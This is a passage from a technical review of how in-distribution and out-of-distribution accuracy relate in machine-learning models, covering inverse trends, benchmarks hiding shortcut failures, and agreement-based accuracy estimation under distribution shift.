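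The size of the shift matters, because this model still outperforms the one without the shortcut when α is below about 1.2. The value of e also matters, because if it were always zero, x would predict y perfectly and the best model would give the shortcut no weight. This may be why the link between region and label did not reverse the trend on FMoW-CS when the labels were clean. Qiao and Low suggest treating information missing from the input as another form of label noise. Both accounts would then describe labels that the core features cannot fully predict.

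### Training models to differ

Teney and colleagues consider their theorem secondary to their experiments, which looked for inverse trends in existing datasets. They started with Camelyon17, the tissue-slide task whose test data come from a new hospital. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch. They used ten new seeds for each network and trained for one to ten epochs, which produced 1,000 ordinary models.

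To cover a wider range of behaviour, they also trained last layers in sets of 24 copies, using the loss

classification loss + 10 × Σ (gradient of copy i) · (gradient of copy j)

The sum runs over training images and pairs of copies. A copy's gradient measures how much its top class score changes with each input feature, so the product is large when two copies rely on the same features in the same way. Minimizing the loss pushes the copies to classify well using different features. The team chose 24 copies and a weight of 10 because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies. Repeating the procedure produced 24,000 models.

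Among the ordinary models built on any one network, longer training generally went with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The diverse models had ID accuracies from roughly 70% to nearly 100%, and for several of the networks their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The models with the highest OOD accuracy did not have the highest ID accuracy. The moon-shaped curve has the opposite order, since minority accuracy falls first and then rises.

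Teney and colleagues argue that earlier surveys missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a set of models. They mainly criticize *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which used 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. It found that the two accuracies tend to rise together, though the relation depends heavily on the dataset, and it reported no trade-off in which more accurate models were less robust.

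To test the argument, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The downward slopes disappeared, leaving a nearly vertical band like one that Wenzel and colleagues had found on another dataset. OOD accuracy varied far more between networks than among models built on the same network, so pooling them hid the slopes.

Choosing models by ID accuracy can hide a trade-off in the same way. Teney and colleagues give the example of the Spawrious benchmark, whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods had 98–99% ID accuracy, which left almost no variation from which to detect a correlation.

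### Would ordinary training produce these models?

One objection is that the diverse models are artificial. Developers do not normally train 24 copies of a model to rely on different features, and few would deploy a tumour classifier with 80% ID accuracy when one with 97% is available. Miller and colleagues' conjecture covers only models trained by empirical risk minimization, and they found a poor linear fit on Camelyon17, so an inverse trend there does not contradict their survey.

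Teney and colleagues reply that the inverse trend depends mainly on the data and on which classifiers are possible, and much less on how those classifiers are found. They also say they need only show that inverse trends occur, because they are criticizing researchers who assume a positive trend without checking. This reply is enough to defend the claim that inverse trends can occur, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to a harmful trade-off.

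The 1,000 ordinary models are better evidence on that point, but the effect among them is small. In the comparison using slides from a hospital set aside for validation, models built on the same pretrained network differed by only about two percentage points in either ID or OOD accuracy. Someone choosing among them by ID accuracy would lose little OOD accuracy, and the choice of pretrained network would matter much more.

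The team later added five datasets without using the diversity method. They chose them without knowing what patterns to expect. They used ordinary training and several standard alternatives, such as class balancing and mixup, and plotted every epoch of ten runs per method.

| Dataset | OOD measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research preprints from another period, 172 subjects | Accuracy | Clear trade-off |
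| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments, online comments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, very little when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits from another period | Average and worst-period accuracy | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmissions from another period | AUROC, a ranking score | Mostly positive |

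Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns in four of the five datasets, but in the yearbook data the pattern is a small exception to a positive trend. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, OOD accuracy is measured on the worst group, so these results are closer to the group trade-offs of the previous two sections than to a reversal over a whole test set. The preprint abstracts are the clearest case of a whole-test-set reversal under standard training, but some of the difference between methods may come from changes in how common each subject is, because several methods change the weight of each class.

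These results largely answer the objection that only artificial models show inverse trends. They also support examining each training run separately, since ID accuracy can keep improving after OOD accuracy has peaked. Teney and colleagues further support their sampling argument by citing Naganuma and colleagues, who tried a wider range of training settings on OOD benchmarks and found more varied relations than a linear trend.

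### How common the conditions are

Nobody seems to have measured how often real datasets combine noisy labels, models that memorize those labels, and a shift that makes a learned shortcut misleading. Teney and colleagues say the frequency of inverse trends is hard to estimate, and their five extra datasets are too few to settle it. Wenzel and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 172 dataset pairs, but they compared finished models, which could hide trade-offs within a training run.

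Benchmarks may also lack inverse trends because of the shifts they contain. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks for spurious correlations do not change those correlations in a way that harms models. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes suitable shifts as ones that reverse the misleading correlation or make it much noisier. In theory, such a shift rules out a strong positive trend. Averages may also conceal some reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace some positive trends to pooling dissimilar test examples.

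If this is right, the many positive trends in published surveys are weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless in practice. A positive trend also does not prove that a benchmark lacks a shortcut that changes between the two distributions. On FMoW-CS with clean labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together even though 90% of the training images followed the pairing of region and label and the out-of-distribution test set did not have that pairing built in.

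## Benchmarks re-examined for failures hidden by averages

A model's accuracy on a test set is an average over its examples. If better models gain on 3,000 images and lose on 1,000, the whole set can still show a positive trend, and the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies alone would not reveal the losses. Several groups have therefore searched standard test sets for images on which better models do worse. Unlike the whole-set reversals in the previous section, their results depend on choosing images after seeing how models classify them, which limits what one can conclude.

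### Accuracy on a single image

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, studied test images one at a time. For each image z they define an accuracy profile:

A_z(p) = the probability that a model with overall accuracy p labels z correctly

To estimate profiles on CIFAR-10, they trained each type of network 50 times, each time on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and tested the network twice per epoch. The profile of an example z at accuracy p is roughly the share of runs that got z right when their overall accuracy was p. On ImageNet, they used ten runs for each of three architectures.

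Some profiles are nearly flat, because even weak networks get the easiest images right and even strong ones get the hardest images wrong. Other profiles follow overall accuracy, so a network with 70% accuracy is right about 70% of the time. The remaining profiles fall over some range, which means that better networks get the image wrong more often. Kaplun and colleagues measure the total fall with

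score(z) = ∫₀¹ max(0, −A_z′(p)) dp

where A_z′ is the slope of the profile. The integral adds up every downward stretch and ignores the rises. If an image's profile falls steadily from 80% to 60% and then climbs to 90%, its score is 0.2. They call an image non-monotone if its score is above 0.1. A significant fraction of the images in standard datasets passed this threshold, including images in ImageNet's own validation set, where there is no shift at all.

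Because the score counts only decreases, chance differences between runs can only raise it. A share near 50% has a standard error of 16 points with ten runs, so some ImageNet images may have passed the threshold by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10, where networks pretrained on ImageNet had almost no non-monotone images.

A falling profile can come from an incomplete label rather than a shortcut. One ImageNet picture labeled "Dalmatian" also shows a soccer ball. Only the better networks have learned to recognize the ball, and this draws them away from the label, which names just one of the two objects.

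Falling profiles also contradict one explanation for the linear trend. In the skill-and-hardness model of Recht and colleagues, a more skilled model does better on every image, so no profile can fall. Their model may still describe average accuracy well, but it is wrong about many individual images.

Kaplun and colleagues next collected non-monotone images into a test set, CIFAR-10-Neg. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, a dataset on which the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models has a very strong positive linear relationship with their accuracy on CIFAR-10. They kept only the images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 labelled correctly, scored these with several ResNet-18 networks, and took the 100 highest-scoring images in each of the ten classes. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points.

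ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell as its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose, which follows from how the team chose the images. DenseNet-121 showed the same fall even though the team didn't use it to choose them, so the images have something in common that affects more than one architecture. Networks pretrained on ImageNet instead improved on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improved on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuned CLIP scored 100% on CIFAR-10-Neg, but only because the team had removed every image it got wrong.

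The CLIP filter is meant to remove wrong labels. If a picture of a truck is labeled "ship", better networks will predict "truck" more often and so score worse on it. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, show why it is hard to separate such labeling errors from shortcuts the networks have learned. They averaged the predictions of several ResNets and measured how uncertain the result was for each image. When the averaged prediction was confident but disagreed with the label, the cause could be a wrong label or a background typical of another class, such as sea behind a plane. The predictions look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires inspecting the image or using another source of labels.

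### Searching for an inverse trend

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues look for whole subsets of a test set on which the trend is negative. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a matrix Z that has one row per model and one column per OOD example. Z_ij is 1 if model i labels example j correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A list s marks each example as in the subset (1) or out of it (0). For a subset of S examples, model i's accuracy is

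acc_i(s) = (1/S) · Σ_j Z_ij · s_j

The goal is to find the s that minimizes the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset, with both on probit axes. Only the choice of OOD examples changes.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Adding the best example at each step is not reliable either, because an example's effect on the correlation depends on which others are already in the subset. The team therefore relaxes the problem, letting each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimize

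corr(acc_ID, acc(s)) + λ · (S − Σ_j s_j)²

The second term, with weight λ, keeps the total close to the intended size S. This procedure finds a good subset but not necessarily the best one.

A search over thousands of examples could exploit the chance errors of particular models. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models at random, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to compare versions of the search, and 20% to compute the reported correlations. They had between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, some pretrained and some trained from scratch.

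The largest effect was on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect whether a scan shows any abnormality. The models were trained on four public collections, and the OOD scans came from a fifth. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all 71,433 scans, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the correlation was 0.89 over all the images from a camera not used in training, but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16% of those images.

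For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which the team calls an inverse trend. The last column uses Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' ranks and is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset with inverse trend | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
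| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, object photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

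For the 55,000 X-rays, the correlation is −0.60 in the paper's main plot and −0.46 in its full results. The difference matters little, because the correlation was −0.91 or lower at every subset size from 750 to 45,000 and then rose to about zero at 60,000.

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the online comments, but not for PACS or the slides from hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. A few models with extreme accuracies may explain the negative linear correlations there. So on PACS even the 6% is doubtful, and the evidence for a hidden inverse trend is weak.

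### What the size of a subset means

Examples on which all models do equally well can make a subset larger without changing the direction of its trend. An inverse trend on 77% of the X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse on most patients. The table shows how many images two invented models get right in a test set of 1,000.

| Images | Model with 70% ID accuracy | Model with 90% ID accuracy |
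|---|---|---|
| 600 that every model gets right | 600 | 600 |
| 300 that better models get right more often | 100 | 250 |
| 100 that better models get right less often | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 76% | 88% |
| Accuracy on the 600 and the 100 together | 94% | 90% |

The subset in the last row contains 70% of the images and shows an inverse trend, but the better model does worse on only 100 of them. A search for a subset of a given size will tend to fill it with neutral examples like the other 600, because they weaken a negative correlation the least. The percentages for real datasets are therefore closer to upper limits on the share of affected examples than to estimates of it. The number of points that better models lose on the subset would be a better measure of the harm than the correlation is.

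### Chance, wrong labels and shortcuts

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the inverse trends to spurious correlations. But they chose the subsets for their negative correlation, so the sign alone is not evidence of any particular cause.

The controls deal well with the possibility that the inverse trend arose by chance. The held-out models had no influence on the choice of examples, so a subset that exploited the other models' accidental errors should not have shown an inverse trend again. Random subsets of the same size generally kept the positive trend, with a correlation of 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so small samples are not the cause either. Dividing the models at random can still put closely related ones, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, in both groups, so the team repeated the test with separate architecture families for choosing examples and for testing. In the example shown, chest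 X-rays, the inverse trend became weaker but did not disappear.

None of these controls rules out wrong labels. Every competent model's prediction will differ from a wrong label, whether or not that model was used to choose the subset. In a two-class task, a model that predicts the true class 90% of the time scores 10% on examples whose labels are all wrong, while a model that is right 70% of the time scores 30%. A minority of wrong labels in a subset is enough to reverse the ranking of models if the other examples are neutral. The 100 images in the invented test set could be mislabelled.

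The team answers this objection with a comparison to the examples that models misclassify most often. They report correlations near zero on these examples and conclude that their method doesn't confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty, such as uniform label noise. The full results are less clear. For the hardest 1,000 X-rays or fewer, the correlation is exactly zero, probably because every model misclassifies all of them, which leaves no variation to correlate. The correlation is −0.44 for the hardest 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for the hardest 500 slides from hospital 5, a pattern that wrong labels would produce.

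At larger subset sizes, the hardest X-rays clearly differ from those selected by OODSelect. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.08 on the 25,000 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.98 on the 25,000 selected by OODSelect. The selected X-rays are therefore not just the hardest ones, but they could still be a mixture of mislabelled and neutral X-rays.

The tests with vision-language models provide better evidence. These models, which include CLIP, classify images zero-shot and so had no training on the ID data for the task. On every image dataset, their accuracy on the ID data correlated positively with their accuracy on the chosen subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tissue slides. If most labels in a subset were wrong, models with higher ID accuracy should have had lower accuracy on that subset. The reversal seems to depend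 on training on the ID data, as expected if the models learned a shortcut there. CIFAR-10-Neg also fits this explanation, since pretraining restored the positive trend on the same images and labels.

This evidence also has limits. A positive trend among zero-shot models does not rule out a minority of wrong labels, because examples that are neutral for trained models may not be neutral for zero-shot ones. On tissue slides, where zero-shot CLIP has scored close to chance, the correlation may mostly reflect how often each model answers "tumour". Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against calling the vision-language models robust, because both sets of images may be unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

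Distance from the ID images alone does not explain the inverse trends either. Subsets made up of the OOD images farthest from the ID images, as measured by CLIP embeddings, often showed a positive correlation. On Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones tend to show centred animals in daylight, like the training images. Subsets selected separately at different sizes also overlapped more than random ones would, so the search repeatedly selects the same examples, but mislabelled examples would produce the same kind of overlap.

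To establish that the models use a shortcut, it would help to know which feature they rely on. The X-rays are the best place to look because they come with medical and demographic records. Scans labeled "Pleural Other" made up 68% of the chosen subset and 61% of the full set, and the shares of patients by sex and race and of scans with support devices also differed significantly. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but the higher share of such patients in the subset doesn't establish this. A direct test would plot accuracy on all patients with pleural conditions against ID accuracy. For the other image datasets, the team asked language models to describe what set the chosen images apart. The answers included "frost" and "motion blur", and the team judges the method inconsistent.

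Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint's abstract that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of pooling unlike examples, and in the abstract published at NeurIPS that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the weaker wording. Better models do lose accuracy on some examples in several benchmarks, and some of the losses probably come from shortcuts, but the study does not establish how many. Having people relabel a random sample from each subset would answer much of that question. The evidence for the moon-shaped curve does not have the selection problem, because Liang and colleagues defined their groups before looking at the models' errors.

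### Test sets on which shortcuts still work

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues question whole benchmarks. Many domain generalization benchmarks are meant to test whether a model avoids shortcuts, which works only if using the shortcut lowers accuracy on the test data. They call a benchmark misspecified for this purpose if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does best after the shift.

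*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets, to test whether special training methods help under realistic conditions. It compared nine algorithms using the same rules for choosing the final model. Ordinary training, carefully carried out, matched or beat the alternatives on every dataset. The special methods could still be removing shortcuts. If those shortcuts also help on DomainBed's test data, removing them would not improve accuracy and might even lower it.

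The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. In the earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen and two co-authors, the condition was that the shift reverses the misleading correlation or sufficiently lowers its signal-to-noise ratio.

A small invented example shows how much "sufficiently" can demand. Let c and s again be the pushes from the core features and the shortcut, in standard deviations of the score. The shift multiplies the shortcut's push by r and changes nothing else. The model's accuracy is then

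acc(r) = Φ(c + r · s)

Suppose one model uses the shortcut (c = 0.8, s = 1) and another ignores it (c = 1, s = 0). The second model has a larger c because the shortcut adds no noise to its score.

| Strength of shortcut after shift (r) | Model that uses shortcut | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 96% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 79% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 42% | 84% |

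When the shortcut is at half strength, the model that uses it loses six points but still scores well above the other model. A researcher who tested both models at r = 0.5 would see ID and OOD accuracy rise together and might conclude that the shortcut was harmless. The ranking changes only when the shortcut has lost more than 80% of its strength.

Colored MNIST has three versions, called +90%, +80% and −90%. The first two share the usual relation between colour and label, and the third reverses it. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods had high accuracy on the first two versions and poor accuracy on the reversed one. Adding another training set with the usual relation left a wide gap between the worst and the typical accuracy, but adding one with the reversed relation made the gap much smaller,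 since colour was then no longer a consistent guide during training. Whether a test set exposes a shortcut therefore also depends on the training data.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the linear trend disappears when their conditions hold, so a strong positive trend is a sign that a benchmark is misspecified. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show the trend. The datasets came from DomainBed and *WILDS*, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The OODSelect results are consistent with this finding, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on the full test sets.

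The team also catalogues the few datasets that meet the conditions, and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing them to. Stanford HAI singles out CivilComments as evidence that spurious correlations are a concern in text too. How researchers split a dataset matters here, because the CivilComments split in the OODSelect study had a correlation of 0.98. The team further recommends not averaging results over datasets, which can hide large differences, and choosing models by criteria that reflect their intended use.

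The advice to prefer benchmarks without a linear trend could lead researchers to choose noisy datasets if they select only for a weak correlation. The theorem implies that a benchmark with a strong positive trend fails the conditions, but a benchmark without one does not necessarily meet them. Camelyon17's scatter, for example, may come from having only ten test slides.

### Whether a correlation that still helps is spurious

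One can accept the audit but draw the opposite lesson, that a correlation may not be harmfully spurious if it keeps helping prediction across new hospitals, cameras and years. Salaudeen and colleagues associate this view with Wenzel and colleagues, whose own claim is narrower and rests on a large experiment.

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks, trained on one dataset in a task and tested on the others. Their plots of OOD against ID accuracy showed four patterns: a rising line, a vertical band, a flat band near zero OOD accuracy, and a shapeless cloud. They never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose, and they advise developers to maximize ID accuracy. They allow that such trade-offs may exist, but suggest that these are uncommon in test sets not chosen adversarially, and they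 warn against generalizing from adversarial ones.

That warning applies to CIFAR-10-Neg and the OODSelect subsets, since researchers built both from models' errors. Accuracy on such a subset doesn't estimate a model's accuracy in actual use. For a hospital that wants the fewest errors overall, the correlation of 0.86 across all the X-rays is more relevant than the negative correlation on a selected subset.

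The experiment is weaker evidence that shortcuts are rare. All of its networks were pretrained, and Kaplun and colleagues found that pretraining removes most falling profiles on CIFAR-10. Its plots also average over whole test sets, which would make a loss on some examples hard to see. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, which is a reason to test on several shifted datasets.

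Salaudeen and colleagues reply that relying on a correlation can harm people who don't fit it, even if the correlation holds in every dataset. If an occupation is mostly male in both the training and test data, a model that infers occupation from gender will do well on average in both but keep misclassifying women in that occupation.

Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Scans from another hospital would probably also include treated patients with tubes, so the shortcut could raise accuracy there too, and the benchmark would show a positive trend. But the model could still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient. Overall accuracy at the second hospital would fairly measure performance on its archived scans, but it would be a poor guide to how well the model works for diagnosis.

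## Predicting accuracy after a shift without labels

When models follow a linear trend, anyone who knows the line can predict a new model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. But fitting the line takes labelled examples from the shifted distribution, which are often expensive. Unlabelled examples are much easier to get. A new hospital, for instance, has plenty of tissue slides before a pathologist has marked the tumours on them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that unlabelled examples are often enough to estimate the line.

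Their method relies on agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same prediction. They plotted pairs of networks on probit axes, with ID agreement on the horizontal and OOD agreement on the vertical. Where accuracies followed a line, agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The last two columns of the table apply each line to a model with 90% ID accuracy.

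| Shifted data | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | OOD accuracy from accuracy line | OOD accuracy from agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 80.0% | 80.9% |
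| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 85.5% | 86.5% |

The slopes differed by a statistically significant amount only on CIFAR-10.2. The agreement line gives the higher prediction in every row, though usually by only a point or two. On Camelyon17's tissue slides and the wildlife photographs, neither accuracies nor agreements fell close to a line.

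Agreement and accuracy fall on the same line even for pairs of networks whose agreement does not equal their accuracy, including pairs with different architectures and pairs from different stages of one training run. Earlier work had found that agreement roughly equals accuracy on ID data for networks with the same architecture and different random seeds, but this does not fully explain the match. The match seemed specific to neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests and nearest neighbours shared the networks' accuracy line, but their agreements followed different lines.

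### From agreement to a prediction

The simpler of two algorithms, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled examples.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the ID examples and on the unlabelled OOD examples.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Predict each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

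Suppose three invented models, A, B and C, have ID accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, and agree as follows.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 74% |
| A and C | 84% | 71% |
| B and C | 82% | 66% |

The line through the three pairs has a slope of about 0.82 and an intercept of about −0.31. Model A's ID probit is 1.28, so its predicted OOD probit is 0.82 × 1.28 − 0.31 = 0.74, which corresponds to an accuracy of 77%.

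ALine-S uses OOD agreement only to fit the line. The second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses it to adjust the prediction for each model. Let v be a model's ID accuracy in probits, which is known, and u its OOD accuracy in probits, which is not. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then for any models i and j

½(u_i + u_j) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · [½(v_i + v_j) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)]

Each pair supplies one such equation, and least squares finds the values of u that fit them best. The system needs at least three models to have a unique solution.

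| Model | ID accuracy | ALine-S prediction | ALine-D prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| B | 85% | 71% | 67% |
| C | 80% | 65% | 66% |

Both of B's pairs agree less on the shifted data than the fitted line predicts, so ALine-D lowers B's estimate.

### Errors compared with other estimators

Most other methods use a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own prediction. Average confidence uses the mean of these probabilities as the predicted accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) learns a threshold on ID data and predicts that accuracy equals the share of OOD examples with confidence above it. Another method uses OOD agreement itself as the estimate. The table gives the average error that Baek and colleagues measured for each method, in percentage points.

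| Shifted data | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 66.2 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photographs | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Where the trend is linear, ALine-D's estimates are only slightly more accurate than ATC's, and ATC did better on ImageNetV2. ATC was less accurate for weak models than for strong ones, whereas ALine-D worked about equally well for both. ALine-D also lets a user check without labels whether the agreements follow a line, which can warn them that its estimates may be unreliable. It can also work with snapshots of one network from a single training run, which gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

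### Why the two lines might coincide

The random-feature theory of Lee and colleagues explains why the slopes match, but not why the intercepts do. In their regression setting, error and disagreement each contain a term that changes with the number of random features. A shift multiplies that term by the same factor in both, so both lines have that factor as their slope.

The intercepts differ because disagreement and error have different limits. When two models share their training data but draw different random features, their predictions converge as the number of features grows, so their disagreement falls to zero on both distributions, but their errors generally do not. If the models instead share their random features and have different training data, their disagreements don't follow a line.

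Lee and colleagues also found a case where the warning sign fails. They trained random-feature models on Camelyon17 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Disagreement followed a linear trend under the shift, but error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels, which alters accuracy but not agreement, because agreement does not depend on the labels. A linear trend in agreement therefore does not prove a linear trend in accuracy, at least for models of this kind.

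### Fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained for a long time on the task. Foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, are often fine-tuned only briefly. Two models that start from the same pretrained weights may then make nearly the same predictions, which would make their agreement too high.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the fine-tuned copies differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of training examples, and random subsets of the data. Only random starting weights reliably made the accuracy and agreement lines match. With the other two methods, the agreement line lay closer to the diagonal, so it understated the drop in accuracy. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. The image models are linear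 classifiers on CLIP features, and the text models are fully fine-tuned versions of GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

| Shifted data | Random last layer | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions on Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions on Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

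The CLIP result shows that the match can also occur in linear classifiers that use good features, so it is not unique to deep networks trained from scratch. On text tasks, fine-tuned models from the Llama, GPT and OPT families shared one accuracy line and one agreement line. In that mixed collection, ALine-D's error on the Amazon questions was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for ATC. On ImageNetV2, ATC had the lower error, at 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D.

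These comparisons exclude shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, so they cover only cases where the method's own check supports using it. The method was unreliable for comparing different pretrained models zero-shot. No theory yet explains why the last layer's starting weights matter so much.

### Shared errors and overestimated accuracy

Models that rely on the same shortcut can agree even when they are wrong. Liang and colleagues plotted agreement alongside accuracy for the 500 models on each of their subpopulation datasets. On the three datasets with a rare group but no spurious correlation, the two curves matched almost perfectly. On the three with a spurious correlation, both curves formed a moon shape, but the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so using agreement to estimate OOD accuracy would give too high a figure.

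Models of every quality may pick up the same spurious correlation to some degree and therefore make similar mistakes. Suppose two models each score 95% on the majority group and 55% on the minority group in a two-class task. If the training mix is 90% majority and 10% minority, and the test mix is even, each model has 91% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy. If their majority errors are independent, their agreement depends on how much their minority errors overlap.

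| Overlap of minority errors | Agreement on minority | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% |
| Partly shared | 80% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Identical | 100% | 91.5% | 95.3% |

In the first row, agreement falls by 16 points under the shift, just as accuracy does. With partly shared errors it falls by only 4 points, and with identical errors it rises. In those two cases, the shift would look mild or harmless from the agreement line.

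Liang and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of independence between models' errors, but image classifiers share many errors even without a strong shortcut. The overestimate in this example occurs because errors overlap much more on the group that becomes more common. Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may not solve the problem.

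*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing estimators for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, and adds predictions from an outside foundation model. These predictions could expose a shortcut used by the evaluated model if the foundation model has not learned it too.

### Ranking models

Choosing the best of several models requires only their ranking on the shifted data. ID accuracy gives roughly that ranking if a positive linear trend holds and the models differ enough in accuracy, but the trend can be absent or negative, as *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) also notes.

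*ODP-Bench* is the broadest test of label-free ranking, applying ten methods to 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true accuracy for four of the methods. Difference of confidences compares a model's average confidence on in-distribution and shifted data, and the dispersion score measures how well a model's features separate its predicted classes. In the last three rows, the test data consist only of a group known to be difficult.

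| Shifted data | Agreement | ATC | Difference of confidences | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
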